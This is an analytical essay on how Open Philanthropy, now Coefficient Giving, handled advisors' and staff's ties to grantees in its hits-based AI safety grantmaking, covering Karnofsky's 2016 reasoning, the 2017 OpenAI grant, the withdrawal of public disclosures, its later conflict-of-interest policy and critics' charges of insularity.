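# Conflicts of interest and expert advice in hits-based grantmaking: Open Philanthropy and AI safety

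## Why Karnofsky accepted advisors with ties to grantees

Open Philanthropy, which took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is an American organisation that looks for promising charitable projects and directs grants to them. Its main donors are Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana. Open Philanthropy began as a side project of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld started in 2007 after working together at a hedge fund. Karnofsky recalled in an interview, *The world’s most intellectual foundation is hiring* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), that Tuna and Moskovitz wanted to give away billions of dollars over their lifetimes and found very little guidance on how to do it well. GiveWell set up the project for donors like them, and it became independent on June 1, 2017, as Karnofsky (2017) announced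 in *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization*. By early 2018 it was giving between $100 million and $200 million a year.

Many of its staff belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per unit of money or time. The name became prominent only in 2013, but Karnofsky had been meeting people from the circles behind it since 2007. They introduced him to the idea that a very capable artificial intelligence might pursue goals that conflict with human ones, as he recounts in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (Open Philanthropy, September 2016).

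AI safety, the field that tries to prevent such outcomes, was young and small at the time. The *Timeline of AI safety* places the founding of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with these risks, in 2014, and Open Philanthropy's decision to make the field a focus area in 2016. Even then, Open Philanthropy had one employee working on it full time and several others, including Karnofsky, working on it some of the time. In *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017*, it conceded that it could not yet point to any tangible impact. In a field that small, the people who know enough to advise on a grant are likely to know the applicants too. Karnofsky addressed this problem in "Hits-Based Giving", an essay Open Philanthropy published on April 4, 2016.

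### Hits-based giving

Hits-based giving means funding many projects that will probably fail, expecting a few very large successes to outweigh the failures. Karnofsky explains it with two imaginary grants of $1 million each. The first is certain to prevent 500 premature deaths. The second has a 90% chance of accomplishing nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. He compares them by expected value, which is found by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. The first grant's expected value is 1 × 500 = 500 and the second's is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 5,000 = 500, so a funder who cares only about expected value has no reason to prefer either one. At an Open Philanthropy event in New York in May 2017, Karnofsky said more loosely that if a funder makes ten big bets and nine fail "miserably and even comically", the tenth can still make the whole set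 a very good return.

The arithmetic alone does not show that risky grants do better than safe ones, so Karnofsky needs other reasons to expect that they will. One is that philanthropists have less money than governments but do not have to please voters or shareholders, so they can support projects that nobody else can. Another is that venture capital investors already depend on a few enormous successes for their returns. He also cites historical examples. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the crop research behind the Green Revolution, which many people credit with saving over a billion people from starvation, and the philanthropist Katharine McCormick paid for crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. Karnofsky admits that these examples may reflect survivorship bias, since few people remember the projects that failed, and that he chose them for the size of their effects, regardless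 of whether the effects were good.

A project of this kind tends to look weak at first, because if the evidence for it were strong and the experts agreed, some other funder would probably have paid for it already. Karnofsky therefore lists several sensible-sounding rules that a hits-based funder should not follow, such as demanding strong evidence and deferring to expert opinion. He thinks funders should still listen to experts but be ready to side with some of them against others, and he would take it as a bad sign if no experienced person agreed with him. The list also covers conflicts of interest, which are private ties, such as friendships, that could bias, or seem to bias, a person's judgement in their official role. Karnofsky writes that Open Philanthropy does not "put extremely high weight on avoiding conflicts of interest".

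### From rare successes to friends as advisors

If a few projects produce most of the good, a funder's results depend much more on finding those projects than on how carefully it handles the rest. Finding them early takes someone who knows the field well and sees promise where most people see none. Such people are scarce, and Open Philanthropy deliberately sought them out. It hired specialists with deep experience and strong connections, so they were sometimes friends with many of the people best suited to advise them and many of those best suited to receive grants.

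A rule of recusal, under which anyone with a conflict of interest withdraws, would remove advice on exactly those projects that few outsiders understand. An ordinary funder might lose little, since it would replace one decent grant with another. For a hits-based funder, one missed success can outweigh everything else in the portfolio, so a rule that seems to do little harm on any single grant could prevent most of what the funder might have achieved.

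Karnofsky used himself as an example. His interest in effective altruism had led him to make friends with people who shared it, and he lived with some of them. He spent much of his time with those who most shared his values and his way of weighing evidence. If he had asked his friends to stop advising him and applying to Open Philanthropy, he would have lost some of the people whose opinions he valued most. He thought the problem was even greater for grant investigators, the staff who examine possible grants and recommend whether to make them, because they tended to have the deepest friendships in their own fields.

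Karnofsky rejects a severe rule here, one that would exclude friends as both advisors and applicants. Recusal ordinarily means only that the conflicted person stays out of the decision. A funder could let friends advise and apply, and leave the decision to someone without the tie. His point about lost ideas doesn't count against that arrangement.

The reasoning also somewhat conflates the people who know a field best with those who share the funder's outlook, though the two groups need not be the same. Karnofsky had come to believe that in AI they largely were, and he describes how in the document Open Philanthropy published in September 2016. In 2012 he had written a long criticism of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small non-profit that had been warning about AI for years. The institute had few endorsements from people with relevant credentials, and he took this as a strong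 sign that the real experts had good counterarguments but weren't bothering to make them.

Over the next three years he failed to find the counterarguments. After he moved to San Francisco in 2013, friends who worked in machine learning gave him the impression that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the question or afraid of seeming unserious, and had no concrete reasons to dismiss it. Karnofsky expected AI researchers to ignore or pan Nick Bostrom's book on the subject, *Superintelligence*, when it came out, and its reception surprised him. He concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise. He now thought the effective altruism community was the most likely place to find people who had thought about such unusual topics longer and harder than he had.

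This is decent evidence for part of his argument. Karnofsky was a public critic before he was an ally, and deference to credentialed experts had kept him away from a cause he later thought outstanding. It is weaker evidence that friendship had little to do with the change. He himself judges his changing social circle a real but relatively minor factor, and adds that some of his exposure to the community's views came through a housemate who had much stronger connections to it. An outsider can hardly check his estimate of how much this mattered.

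The contraceptive pill is closer to a historical test, although Karnofsky does not use it as one. McCormick took advice from the activist Margaret Sanger, who, according to Wiblin and Harris, had the idea for the pill. So an advisor with a large personal stake helped bring a donor to a project that changed the lives of women across the world. A strict rule against interested advice would have hindered this. But this is one case, and it is famous because it worked. Histories of philanthropy rarely include donors who backed an interested friend's idea and got nothing for their money.

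Ties were far more common in AI than in most of what Open Philanthropy funded. riceissa (2017) counted the grants for which the funder had published a relationship disclosure, up to August 2017. Six of the 10 AI risk grants had one, accounting for $36.3 million of the $43.7 million given. In criminal justice reform, 6 of 62 grants had one, accounting for $1.8 million of $21.5 million. Ten grants is a small sample, and a disclosure shows only that a tie existed, not that it influenced anyone. Still, the wide gap fits Karnofsky's expectation that a funder with unusual views will find its advisors and grantees in the same community.

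### Five safeguards and the people who apply them

Karnofsky acknowledges that it is sometimes difficult to separate the case for a grant from the relationships around it, and that in those cases there is "a greatly elevated risk that we aren't being objective". He would consider this a major problem for a funder seeking the projects with the best evidence. But he finds the drawbacks less clear for a hits-based funder, and he considers the drawbacks of avoiding such situations too strictly to be unacceptable.

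He offers five safeguards in return:

- Staff always disclose relevant connections to decision-makers.
- Before a decision they always make a strong effort to find other viewpoints, and they give serious thought to the best counterarguments they can identify.
- Key staff aim to understand the most important issues themselves, without relying on the judgement of friends and advisors, as far as this is practical.
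- They always ask themselves how their relationships might be distorting their view.
- They make sure to get input from colleagues who have no conflict of interest or social relationship in the matter.

Karnofsky introduces the five safeguards with the words "we seek to", so they are statements of intention. He doesn't name anyone to check that staff follow them, or set any consequence if staff don't. The safeguards also don't give anyone a veto. Even with all five in place, he expects there will be grants that many of the staff's friends strongly support and that hardly interest anyone outside their circle, and he wants Open Philanthropy to be willing to make them.

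As Open Philanthropy now publishes it, the first safeguard promises internal disclosure, meaning that the people who approve a grant hear about the tie. It does not promise public disclosure. But the text has changed since April 2016. A footnote explains that the funder stopped writing publicly about personal relationships with partner organisations in August 2017 and updated the post to match, but it does not give the earlier wording or identify the sentences that changed. When the essay first appeared, Open Philanthropy did include such ties in its public grant write-ups, as it acknowledges in its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*. The present wording is therefore poor evidence that Karnofsky meant disclosure to be only internal in 2016. The funder's current page on the same subject, Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, draws on the old essay and keeps its preference for high-trust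 relationships, but has no passage on conflicts of interest.

Catching biased recommendations fell mostly to people inside Open Philanthropy, because outsiders were badly placed to check them. Karnofsky warned that the funder's write-ups would often leave readers unsure whether a decision had been a good one. Later in 2016, he reported that two blog posts on the risks of AI had taken him more than 70 hours and still gave only a broad outline of the reasoning.

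Karnofsky wanted few people to have a say in each grant. Hits-based grantmaking requires many judgement calls, Karnofsky (2016) wrote in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, and he thought a compromise among many people with different outlooks would probably be reasonable but almost never extraordinary. In 2016 every grant recommendation needed approval from both Tuna and him. The long-term goal was for the best-informed staff member on each cause to largely determine its strategy and grants. Tuna and Karnofsky would question that person on the most doubtful points without ever requiring a complete explanation, and would ask less as trust grew.

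The rest of the explanation is high-trust relationships. The head of a large funder can't master every field, so the funder needs experts it can trust. But rich funders have trouble getting candid advice. Karnofsky repeated to Wiblin and Harris an old quip that everyone laughs at the jokes of people who give money away, funny or not, because nobody wants to fall out of favour with them. An old friend may be more willing than a stranger to call a plan foolish, though a friend who is also applying for a grant has reason to flatter as well as to be frank.

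These practices are hard to reconcile with the safeguards. Two of the five depend on people other than the grant investigator: the decision-makers who are told about a tie and the colleagues who have none. If one specialist settles most questions and faces less scrutiny every year, those other people do less and less checking. The third safeguard is for key staff to understand the issues themselves, but Karnofsky also advises finding people who are as well informed as possible about matters the staff will never have time to study fully. One of the two approvers was Karnofsky, who counted himself part of the effective altruism community, so he could share a tie that had been fully disclosed to him.

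### What the argument assumes about failure

A small calculation makes the trade visible. The numbers are an illustration and do not estimate anything about Open Philanthropy's real grants.

Suppose a funder makes ten grants of equal size. Of the ten projects it should fund, one will save 5,000 lives and the other nine will achieve nothing, but nobody can tell in advance which one will succeed. Under a strict recusal rule, the funder loses some of its best advice and has a 30% chance of missing the successful project, so the expected result is 0.7 × 5,000 = 3,500 lives saved. Without the rule, the funder hears about every project, but favouritism gives two of the ten grants to friends whose work is worthless. If those two grants displace projects at random, the successful project has a 20% chance of losing its place. The expected result is then 0.8 × 5,000 = 4,000 lives saved, which is 500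 more than under the recusal rule even though a fifth of the money is wasted.

If the two misdirected grants do harm equivalent to 1,000 lives in total, the result for the funder that tolerates ties falls to 4,000 − 1,000 = 3,000, and recusal is better. In general, tolerating ties is better only when (*m* − *b*) × *V* is greater than *H*, where *m* is the chance that recusal misses the success, *b* is the chance that bias displaces it, *V* is the value of the success and *H* is the harm from the misdirected grants. With the numbers above, recusal is better once the harm exceeds 500 lives, a tenth of the value of the success.

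The argument for accepting ties assumes that a bad grant does little harm beyond wasting the money spent on it. This is roughly true for an investor, who can lose only the stake. Karnofsky also assumes it in his opening example, where the risky grant either saves 5,000 people or accomplishes nothing. His historical cases cannot test the assumption, because he chose them for the size of their effects, good or bad.

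Elsewhere in the essay, Karnofsky advises funders to consider how much damage a project could do if it were misguided, and to proceed more cautiously and look harder for counterarguments when the potential damage is greater. But he never applies this advice to ties with grantees, where it may matter most because an investigator who likes the applicant is also the person estimating the worst case. Coefficient Giving now goes a little further than the 2016 text, acknowledging that failed high-risk bets can have real downsides and aiming for projects "where the worst case is acceptable".

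The calculation also assumed that bias excludes projects at random, which is generous to tolerance, because favouritism probably excludes strangers first. If the one great success is a stranger's project, the chance of losing it rises above 20%, and at 30% the two policies come out equal even if no one does any harm. If the success is more likely to come from inside the circle, as Karnofsky believed, recusal would miss it more often than in the example, and tolerance looks better again. He gives no estimate of either probability.

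## How Open Philanthropy has handled such ties since 2016

### The OpenAI grant

In March 2017, less than a year after "Hits-Based Giving" appeared, Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI, to which Karnofsky had ties through his own household. OpenAI was then a young non-profit whose mission was to build safe AI and spread its benefits widely. It would receive $10 million a year for three years. Karnofsky would join its board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week.

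Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from the money. It wanted to be closely involved with one of the few organisations at the front of AI research, both to learn about the field and to have some say in how OpenAI treated safety. Its reasoning was hits-based, meaning it was willing to spend a lot on a small chance of a very large effect. It thought that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than groups that worked only on reducing risk. It also thought that explaining its full reasoning to readers would be prohibitively difficult.

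Near the end of its account, Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were also its technical advisors, outside researchers it consulted on AI grants. Both lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. Elsewhere in the account, Open Philanthropy counted existing "informal relationships" between the two organisations as an advantage that would "contribute to productive communication".

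Part of this is sensible, because a funder that hopes to influence an organisation from the inside needs people there to talk to it frankly, and housemates probably do. Open Philanthropy also acknowledged that it had disliked OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI broadly, because some breakthroughs might need to stay secret. By 2017 it knew of no clear disagreement that remained.

But the ties were also relevant to the choice of grantee. Open Philanthropy judged that OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, best fitted its criteria, basing this "in large part on the views of our technical advisors". At least two of those advisors worked for one of the two organisations. They were right that OpenAI would be important, as its later history shows. That doesn't settle whether $30 million and a board seat were a good way to make OpenAI safer, and an employee's judgement is most likely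 to be biased on that question.

Open Philanthropy talked to other AI laboratories and safety organisations before deciding. It did not identify anyone without ties who had independently weighed the case. If its 2016 approval rule still applied, Karnofsky was one of the two people who had to agree. The disclosure listed the ties but not what anyone had done about them.

Benjamin Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, criticized the grant in April on other grounds. Some people had called the seat cheap because $30 million was only about 3% of the money OpenAI expected to have. Hoffman thought the low price was the problem, because if the money meant little to OpenAI, it must have wanted something else, most obviously Open Philanthropy's endorsement. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined, so it would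 look like a very strong recommendation.

Commenters disputed this. One pointed out that OpenAI could not yet spend money that had only been pledged, so $30 million might be a large share of its available funds. Another had met nobody who thought better of OpenAI's commitment to safety because of the grant. Hoffman replied that he was worried donors a year later would see the grant and assume that the experts agreed. If the money did matter to OpenAI, he thought helping it grow was a strange way to promote safety, because he believed its mission would increase the risk from AI.

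Moskovitz, one of the two main donors, later answered a question on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, about what Open Philanthropy had done with its seat on OpenAI's board. He put the chance that OpenAI would not have started up without the grant at "effectively 0%", which is hard to dispute because OpenAI was founded in 2015, before the grant. He thought that without the grant OpenAI would most likely have raised money again and created its for-profit arm sooner than it did in 2019, or that its other backers might have given more. He hoped that Open Philanthropy's involvement had slowed OpenAI down and was sceptical that it had sped OpenAI up.

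This partly answers Hoffman's objection to helping OpenAI grow, since money that OpenAI could easily have replaced would have added little to its growth. It doesn't answer his main charge, because if the money was so easy to replace, endorsement becomes a more plausible explanation of what OpenAI gained. However, Moskovitz recalled from the negotiations that Sam Altman, OpenAI's co-founder, had been happy for the funder to join but wouldn't have minded a refusal. This counts somewhat against the endorsement explanation, since it suggests that Altman was not desperate for the funder's approval.

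Moskovitz was vaguer about the benefits. He credited Karnofsky with making room for safety and governance on the board, but he was not sure what he could legally share, and he thought it was hard to establish what any one director had changed. Moskovitz, the grant's donor, has given the fullest public defence of it, after rereading messages from the time and talking to Karnofsky, who took the board seat.

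Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in autumn 2021. Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* reconstructs the board's membership from archived web pages and tax filings. It reports that Karnofsky cited a potential conflict of interest because his wife, the sister in the 2017 disclosure, was helping to start a competitor, Anthropic. OpenAI issued no press release at the time, and Loeber could not establish the exact date of the departure. According to Fortune (2025), Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI in late 2020, so the conflict may have existed for most of a year before Karnofsky resigned. Outsiders cannot tell whether he recused himself from any board decisions during that period.

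Loeber also suspects that Karnofsky picked his own successor, a former Open Philanthropy employee who had joined the board that September. A reader objected that the agreement over the seat lasted only three years, so Karnofsky could have suggested her but could not have forced the board to accept her.

Christiano, one of the two advisors in the disclosure, joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit in September 2026 to work on safety oversight. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticizing the company's safety practices. Open Philanthropy described OpenAI's leaders as "highly value-aligned with us" in 2017 and offered no such disclaimer.

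### The end of public disclosure

Open Philanthropy was already publishing less by the time it made the OpenAI grant. Karnofsky (2016), in *Update on How We’re Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing*, announced that the funder had stopped writing in detail about every grant. The reasoning behind grants had become harder to explain, some of the subjects were controversial, and separate staff now had to produce the public explanations. The general audience had also offered few helpful criticisms. Karnofsky wrote that the funder relied on "the communities with the most knowledge of our issues" for most of its critical feedback. In AI safety, the people best placed to object therefore often had ties of their own.

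In August 2017, five months after the OpenAI announcement, Open Philanthropy generally stopped disclosing ties publicly and removed most of the disclosures already on its website. It left a few in place where people had already discussed the tie in public or where readers needed the disclosure to understand the basic case for a grant. The OpenAI disclosure is still there. Grant investigators still had to report potentially relevant relationships internally, and decision-makers considered these before approving a grant.

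Open Philanthropy gave two reasons: its thinking had changed about what information was important to share publicly, and some disclosures seemed to intrude unnecessarily on the privacy of its staff and grantees. It kept the option of publishing a tie when this would help others learn from its work.

Privacy is a good reason not to publish friendships and romances. Grant applicants have not agreed to have their private lives described on a funder's website, and in a small field even a vague description may identify them. Privacy is a much weaker reason not to publish professional ties, such as advising the funder while working for a grantee. Open Philanthropy could have kept publishing those, or published a yearly count of all ties without names. The other reason is too general to assess.

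The Long-Term Future Fund, another grantmaker within effective altruism, started from much the same premise but favoured disclosure. In a draft policy, *Request for Feedback* (2020), its managers expected to make a significant fraction of their grants to people and organisations they already knew, so they decided that few conflicts should lead to complete recusal. Partly to compensate, they planned to disclose all relevant conflicts whenever they recommended a grant. Karnofsky's argument for accepting ties therefore does not particularly support keeping them private, and might even be a reason for more openness.

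A table that riceissa (2017) compiled on August 12 gives some idea of the information outsiders lost. Of the 202 grants it lists, 26 had a published disclosure. These included 6 of the 11 AI risk grants (the table has one more AI grant than the count quoted earlier) and 20 of the 191 other grants, or about 10%.

Grants with a disclosure made up 83% of the AI money in the table. Without the OpenAI grant, they made up 46% ($6.3 million of $13.7 million), which is still high. The $13.7 million total for the other grants also supports Hoffman's claim that the OpenAI grant was larger than all of them combined.

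These numbers come from public write-ups, so they miss any tie that Open Philanthropy never published. By August 30, Vipul Naik, another outside observer of the funder, was writing about the change of policy. With most disclosures gone, outsiders could not repeat the analysis for later grants, so only Open Philanthropy can know whether ties have become rarer as AI safety has grown.

### A committee for the largest grantees

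Open Philanthropy next changed how it set the size of grants to a number of its largest grantees in the effective altruism community, including some that worked on the long-term future. A small committee of staff and "trusted outside advisors" replaced the recommendation of a single member of staff. Committee members read material from the organisations, discussed it, and each proposed how to divide a fixed budget, with the option of saving some for later. Open Philanthropy then averaged the proposals, according to its *Committee for Effective Altruism Support*, a description last updated in September 2019.

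The funder chose averaging because, in keeping with hits-based giving, it wanted to leave room for individual judgement. Suppose four members of a committee of five would give an organisation $1 million and the fifth would give it $6 million. A majority vote would settle on $1 million, but the average is (4 × 1 + 6) / 5 = $2 million, so the fifth member's view doubles the grant.

Averaging also dilutes one member's favouritism. If one of the five adds $1 million for a friend's organisation, the grant rises by only $200,000, whereas a single official's biased recommendation might pass through in full. But if all five overrate the organisation by $1 million, the grant rises by the full $1 million, because averaging does not reduce a bias that everyone shares. Open Philanthropy described the members as "a small set of close-in people", so shared bias was the more serious danger.

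Open Philanthropy said it needed the committee because of a "sense that we aren't providing the level of accountability, oversight and vetting" that it ideally wanted. It had particular trouble understanding each organisation's strengths, weaknesses and impact well enough, given how much of their funding it supplied. It also thought that individual donors sometimes believed its investigations had gone deeper than they had. This was close to Hoffman's 2017 worry that donors would read too much into a grant, although it concerned a different set of grantees.

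This admission counts against the argument that ties bring knowledge. The grantees came from the funder's community, where its staff had many of their closest contacts, yet the funder did not feel it understood them well enough to oversee them. Part of the difficulty was that the organisations were growing, but staff can evidently know the people who run an organisation without knowing how well it works.

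Open Philanthropy replaced the committee with two of its own grantmaking teams in February 2022. The outside advisors presumably lost their votes, though staff could still ask for their opinions.

### The written policy

Until then, Open Philanthropy had told the public little about the rules its own staff followed. In *Make Conflict of Interest Policies Public* (February 2023), Kaufman asked effective altruism organisations to publish their policies. He had found Open Philanthropy's short page on relationship disclosure but not its full policy, while the Hewlett, Carnegie and Gates foundations had published theirs. He argued that a published policy would let someone worried about a particular case see which rules were supposed to apply. Other forum users also pressed Open Philanthropy to publish its policy.

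Peter Wildeford, who answered for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, expected most of the value to come from detecting conflicts and enforcing the rules, and little from a document that staff did not understand. Kaufman largely agreed, but he still wanted to compare what employers required their staff to disclose, which he thought would vary in important ways.

On April 28, 2024, Aaron Gertler of Open Philanthropy added to the same thread that the funder had published a summary of its policy, so the summary first appeared between February 2023 and that day. Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy that month. Internal disclosure had evidently not made his role there clear enough. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (2024), he wrote that the funder would benefit from "less ambiguity about my role in its funding decisions", especially because he was married to the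 president of a major AI company (Anthropic, where he has since gone to work).

Under the policy, each grant investigator keeps a list of relationships and financial interests that might overlap with their grants, and updates it at least once a year. The list covers family, romantic partners, close friends, former employers, professional mentors and mentees, and anyone who supports them financially. The legal team reviews it, consulting the leadership and sometimes the investigator. The mildest remedy is to tell the other people who approve the grant. The legal team can also call for an independent reviewer, or for the investigator to recuse themselves from the whole investigation. Failing to disclose a conflict may count as a performance issue, but disclosing too much never will.

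The remedy depends on the strength of the conflict, the risk of bias or apparent unfairness, and whether "reasonable alternative reviewers" are available. The last condition makes Karnofsky's 2016 argument part of the written rules. Alternative reviewers are hard to find in a small field such as AI safety, so the legal team has more reason to choose a mild remedy in the fields where ties are most common. The rule for a bottle of wine from a grantee is simpler. Staff should refuse it if that is socially acceptable, and otherwise disclose it if it is worth more than $50.

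The funder's conflict of interest policy has changed since Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving. In the 2025 version, the legal team drew up a list of "material conflicts" that required the investigator to take certain steps. In the 2026 version, titled *Conflict of Interest Policy*, the legal team "recommends mitigation measures". The new wording sounds weaker but may only be an editor's shortening, since the same passage still refers to steps that are "required". Coefficient Giving also dropped several worked examples, including an investigator who handles a grant to a friend or romantic partner and a team member whose spouse is an executive at a grantee.

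The more substantial change is a new section on boards. Coefficient Giving now generally discourages staff from serving on boards, especially those of grantees or potential grantees, because a director's duties of loyalty and confidentiality can conflict with a staff member's duties to the funder. It still allows board service under certain conditions, but suggests that staff instead attend meetings as observers or give detailed feedback. In 2017, a seat on the grantee's board was the funder's main reason for making its largest AI grant up to that point.

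The current rules would have covered some of that grant's ties and perhaps missed others. If Karnofsky counted as an investigator, he would have had to list his fiancée's family and his close friends, and the legal team could have called for an independent reviewer. But the policy applies to "team members", and the public summary doesn't extend it to outside researchers whom the funder consults. An advisor who recommends their own employer might therefore fall outside the policy, unless an investigator also lists the advisor as a friend or mentor. The summary also doesn't commit Open Philanthropy to publishing any ties.

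It also does not provide for appeals. In a forum debate about whether the effective altruism community should have more say over grants, Moskovitz had suggested an appeals board for complaints about conflicts of interest or retaliation. He said Open Philanthropy would keep the formal power but would have strong reasons to defer to the board. He thought the forum itself served that purpose for the time being, but it can do so only for ties that its users know about.

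The policy firmly enforces one of Karnofsky's five safeguards, telling decision-makers about relevant connections. In 2016, staff sought to do this. Disclosure now comes with a list, a deadline, review by a team and a possible penalty. The legal team can now also require input from colleagues without a conflict as a remedy, but only case by case, and less easily when such colleagues are scarce.

The policy leaves the other three to judgement. It does not require staff to seek opposing viewpoints, to understand the main issues without relying on friends, or to ask how a relationship might be distorting their view, though a yearly list may prompt some reflection on the last. These habits are hard to write into a rule because a lawyer can check that a list is up to date but not that an investigator took a counterargument seriously. The public summary also gives no figures on how often the legal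 team orders recusal, which would be easier to report.

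## The case that AI safety funding is insular

When Moskovitz said that the Effective Altruism Forum already served as an appeals board for conflicts of interest, one user noticed how few specific criticisms of Open Philanthropy the forum contained and started a thread to collect some. Rejected applicants, journalists and some of the funder's grantees have since made similar charges that AI safety funding is insular, meaning that funders, advisors and grantees come from one small circle and hear few outside views. The charge of insularity covers at least four different complaints, and a good answer to one may not address the others.

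### Favouritism

The user began with alignment, the branch of AI safety that tries to make AI systems act according to human values. By the user's list, all the organisations that had received substantial funding for alignment over two years were in the San Francisco Bay Area. The user concluded from this that close ties to Open Philanthropy's staff greatly improve an applicant's chances and seem "almost necessary". The user blamed loose norms about conflicts of interest and a single funder's power to block a project that a highly respected researcher might consider extremely valuable, rather than any individual.

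A reply listed the technical AI safety grants of $1 million or more that Open Philanthropy made in 2021 and 2022, which total about $51 million. Redwood Research, a non-profit in Berkeley, received $20.1 million in two grants. Professors at many universities shared $14.4 million, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, received $11.3 million. It would be odd if all those professors were close to the funder's staff, so "almost necessary" is too strong. The Alignment Research Center is harder for the critics to explain. It received only $265,000, although its founder, Paul Christiano, had a tie to Karnofsky that is one of the few Open Philanthropy has published. But the list doesn't show how much anyone asked for or who knew whom, and about 40% of the money went to Redwood.

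Another commenter questioned the inference itself. Working on alignment could lead people both to meet grantmakers who care about alignment and to apply for alignment grants. Suppose that nearly all alignment researchers know a grantmaker, and that half of all alignment researchers get funded regardless of whether they know one. Then nearly every grantee will have a tie to a grantmaker, even though the ties didn't affect who got funded.

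This is a good objection, but it only shows that the pattern fits both explanations. To tell them apart, someone would have to compare rejection rates among applicants who do similar work, some with ties and some without, and only the funder has the rejected applications.

The replies also give a reason to doubt Karnofsky's original argument, which treated the field's small size as something a funder has to accept. One commenter who had spent time in Berkeley described researchers and grantmakers who share offices, parties and friends, and would have trouble dating anyone outside that circle. People had moved there because being near others in the field made them more productive, so the smallness is partly a choice. Another commenter asked whether Open Philanthropy had considered leaving the Bay Area.

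The user who started the thread preferred regranting, in which a funder gives many people outside its staff their own budgets to hand out. The commenter from Berkeley suspected that the regrantors would mostly be existing grantees. A smaller proposal was to publish the share of funding in each field that goes to organisations whose leaders have had intimate relationships with Open Philanthropy's grantmakers. Open Philanthropy could do this with little effort and without naming anyone.

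### Evaluators with one kind of experience

In June 2025 the head of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, complained that the people judging AI safety grant applications had learned grantmaking almost entirely from each other. He had reviewed the public profiles of AI safety grantmakers at Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Macroscopic Ventures and Longview Philanthropy. He found six people who had worked for charities outside effective altruism, but nobody who had made grants at a mainstream foundation.

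He had an obvious stake in this. He had sought money from all five funders, and by the time he wrote, his group had run out of funds and stopped work. In its rejection letter, Open Philanthropy praised the group's policy ideas but doubted the group's "political aptitudes" and lobbying record. Still, anyone can check a census of public profiles, and its accuracy doesn't depend on whether his group deserved a grant.

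Grantmakers' inexperience and lack of training would matter less if they could learn from results. A funder that fights malaria can see whether infections fall, but one that pays for AI policy papers is trying to prevent a catastrophe that hasn't happened, so it may never find out which grants helped.

He based his remedy on his previous job, in which he ran grant competitions for homelessness services in about 30 counties for five years. Federal law required a written rubric, a list of criteria with points attached. A rehousing programme could earn up to 8 points for providing as many apartments as it had pledged, up to 3 for enrolling clients in health insurance and up to 2 for helping them raise their incomes. A panel of independent judges rated the criteria that couldn't be counted, and the final scores were public. He wanted AI safety funders to do something similar, though they could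 overrule a score if they wrote down why. He estimated that this would cost Open Philanthropy about $600,000 a year, when it was giving more than $100 million a year to AI governance alone.

He sent the five funders a draft a week before publishing. Several people sent corrections, but he thought none of them affected his main point. One grantmaker feared that applicants would chase the targets, for instance by booking hundreds of pointless meetings with congressional staff. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund doubted that any functional fund in the world had formal criteria, but the homelessness programme is one that does. Another manager had once liked the idea of scoring grants in "micro-dooms", each a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of catastrophe. He had since decided that such estimates were too hard to get right and that grantmakers mostly had to rely on their best guesses.

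Open Philanthropy published criteria for its AI governance grants, including track record and cost-effectiveness, but it weighed them "holistically" and gave his group no scores.

A rubric suits homelessness services because people broadly agree on what counts as success. Hits-based funders look for projects people disagree about, and a panel of independent judges would probably give those low scores. Letting the funder overrule a score solves much of this problem. The funder would record each exception in writing, so a later reviewer could check whether the exceptions went mostly to friends. This seems a small enough demand that a funder of this size should not dismiss it, even if the scores themselves turned out to be nearly worthless.

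The funder's staff have pointed to hiring to explain the shortage of experienced evaluators. Peter Favaloro, who worked on technical AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote that a lack of grantmakers had held back its giving in that area, and that recruiting them was part of the difficulty. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads its work on AI governance and policy, defended hiring beginners. In forum comments after the funder became Coefficient Giving, he said that generalist grantmaking jobs often suit people straight out of university, and that four such hires had "moved tons of money" within 18 months. The amount they moved is a poor measure of how well they chose grants.

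Alexander Berger, the chief executive, says that many of the staff come from outside effective altruism. But the example he gave in an interview, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), was a vaccine developer, and the complaint is about AI.

### Shared blind spots

A conflict of interest policy can't prevent a mistake that everybody shares when nobody has a private stake in it. This is the main worry in *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer. The article reports that Coefficient Giving has spent more than $205 million on "navigating transformative AI" since January 2024. A close-knit group of like-minded donors also funds many of the programmes that train new researchers, so the same outlook can shape who enters the field and what they work on.

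The article's main example is mechanistic interpretability, which studies a neural network's internal parts to try to work out how it reaches its answers. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and attributed it to the sentiments of Anthropic's leaders and "associated grantmakers". Some researchers in the older field of natural language processing complained that the newcomers ignored academic venues and kept rediscovering existing methods. In the week the article appeared, Google DeepMind announced that it was pulling back from some of its work on the subject.

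This suggests, but doesn't show, that grantmakers made interpretability fashionable. Students also wanted to work on it, and some academics took it up because those students needed advisors. DeepMind's retreat could count in the field's favour, since it means insiders sometimes correct their own enthusiasms.

A shared outlook poses a problem for hits-based giving. If a funder makes ten independent bets, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If all ten depend on the same idea, and that idea has a 10% chance of being right, the chance is only 10%. The expected number of successes is one in both cases, so a funder who considers only that number might see no difference. But the second portfolio is worth much less if its ten teams would all make the same discovery, because the duplicates add little.

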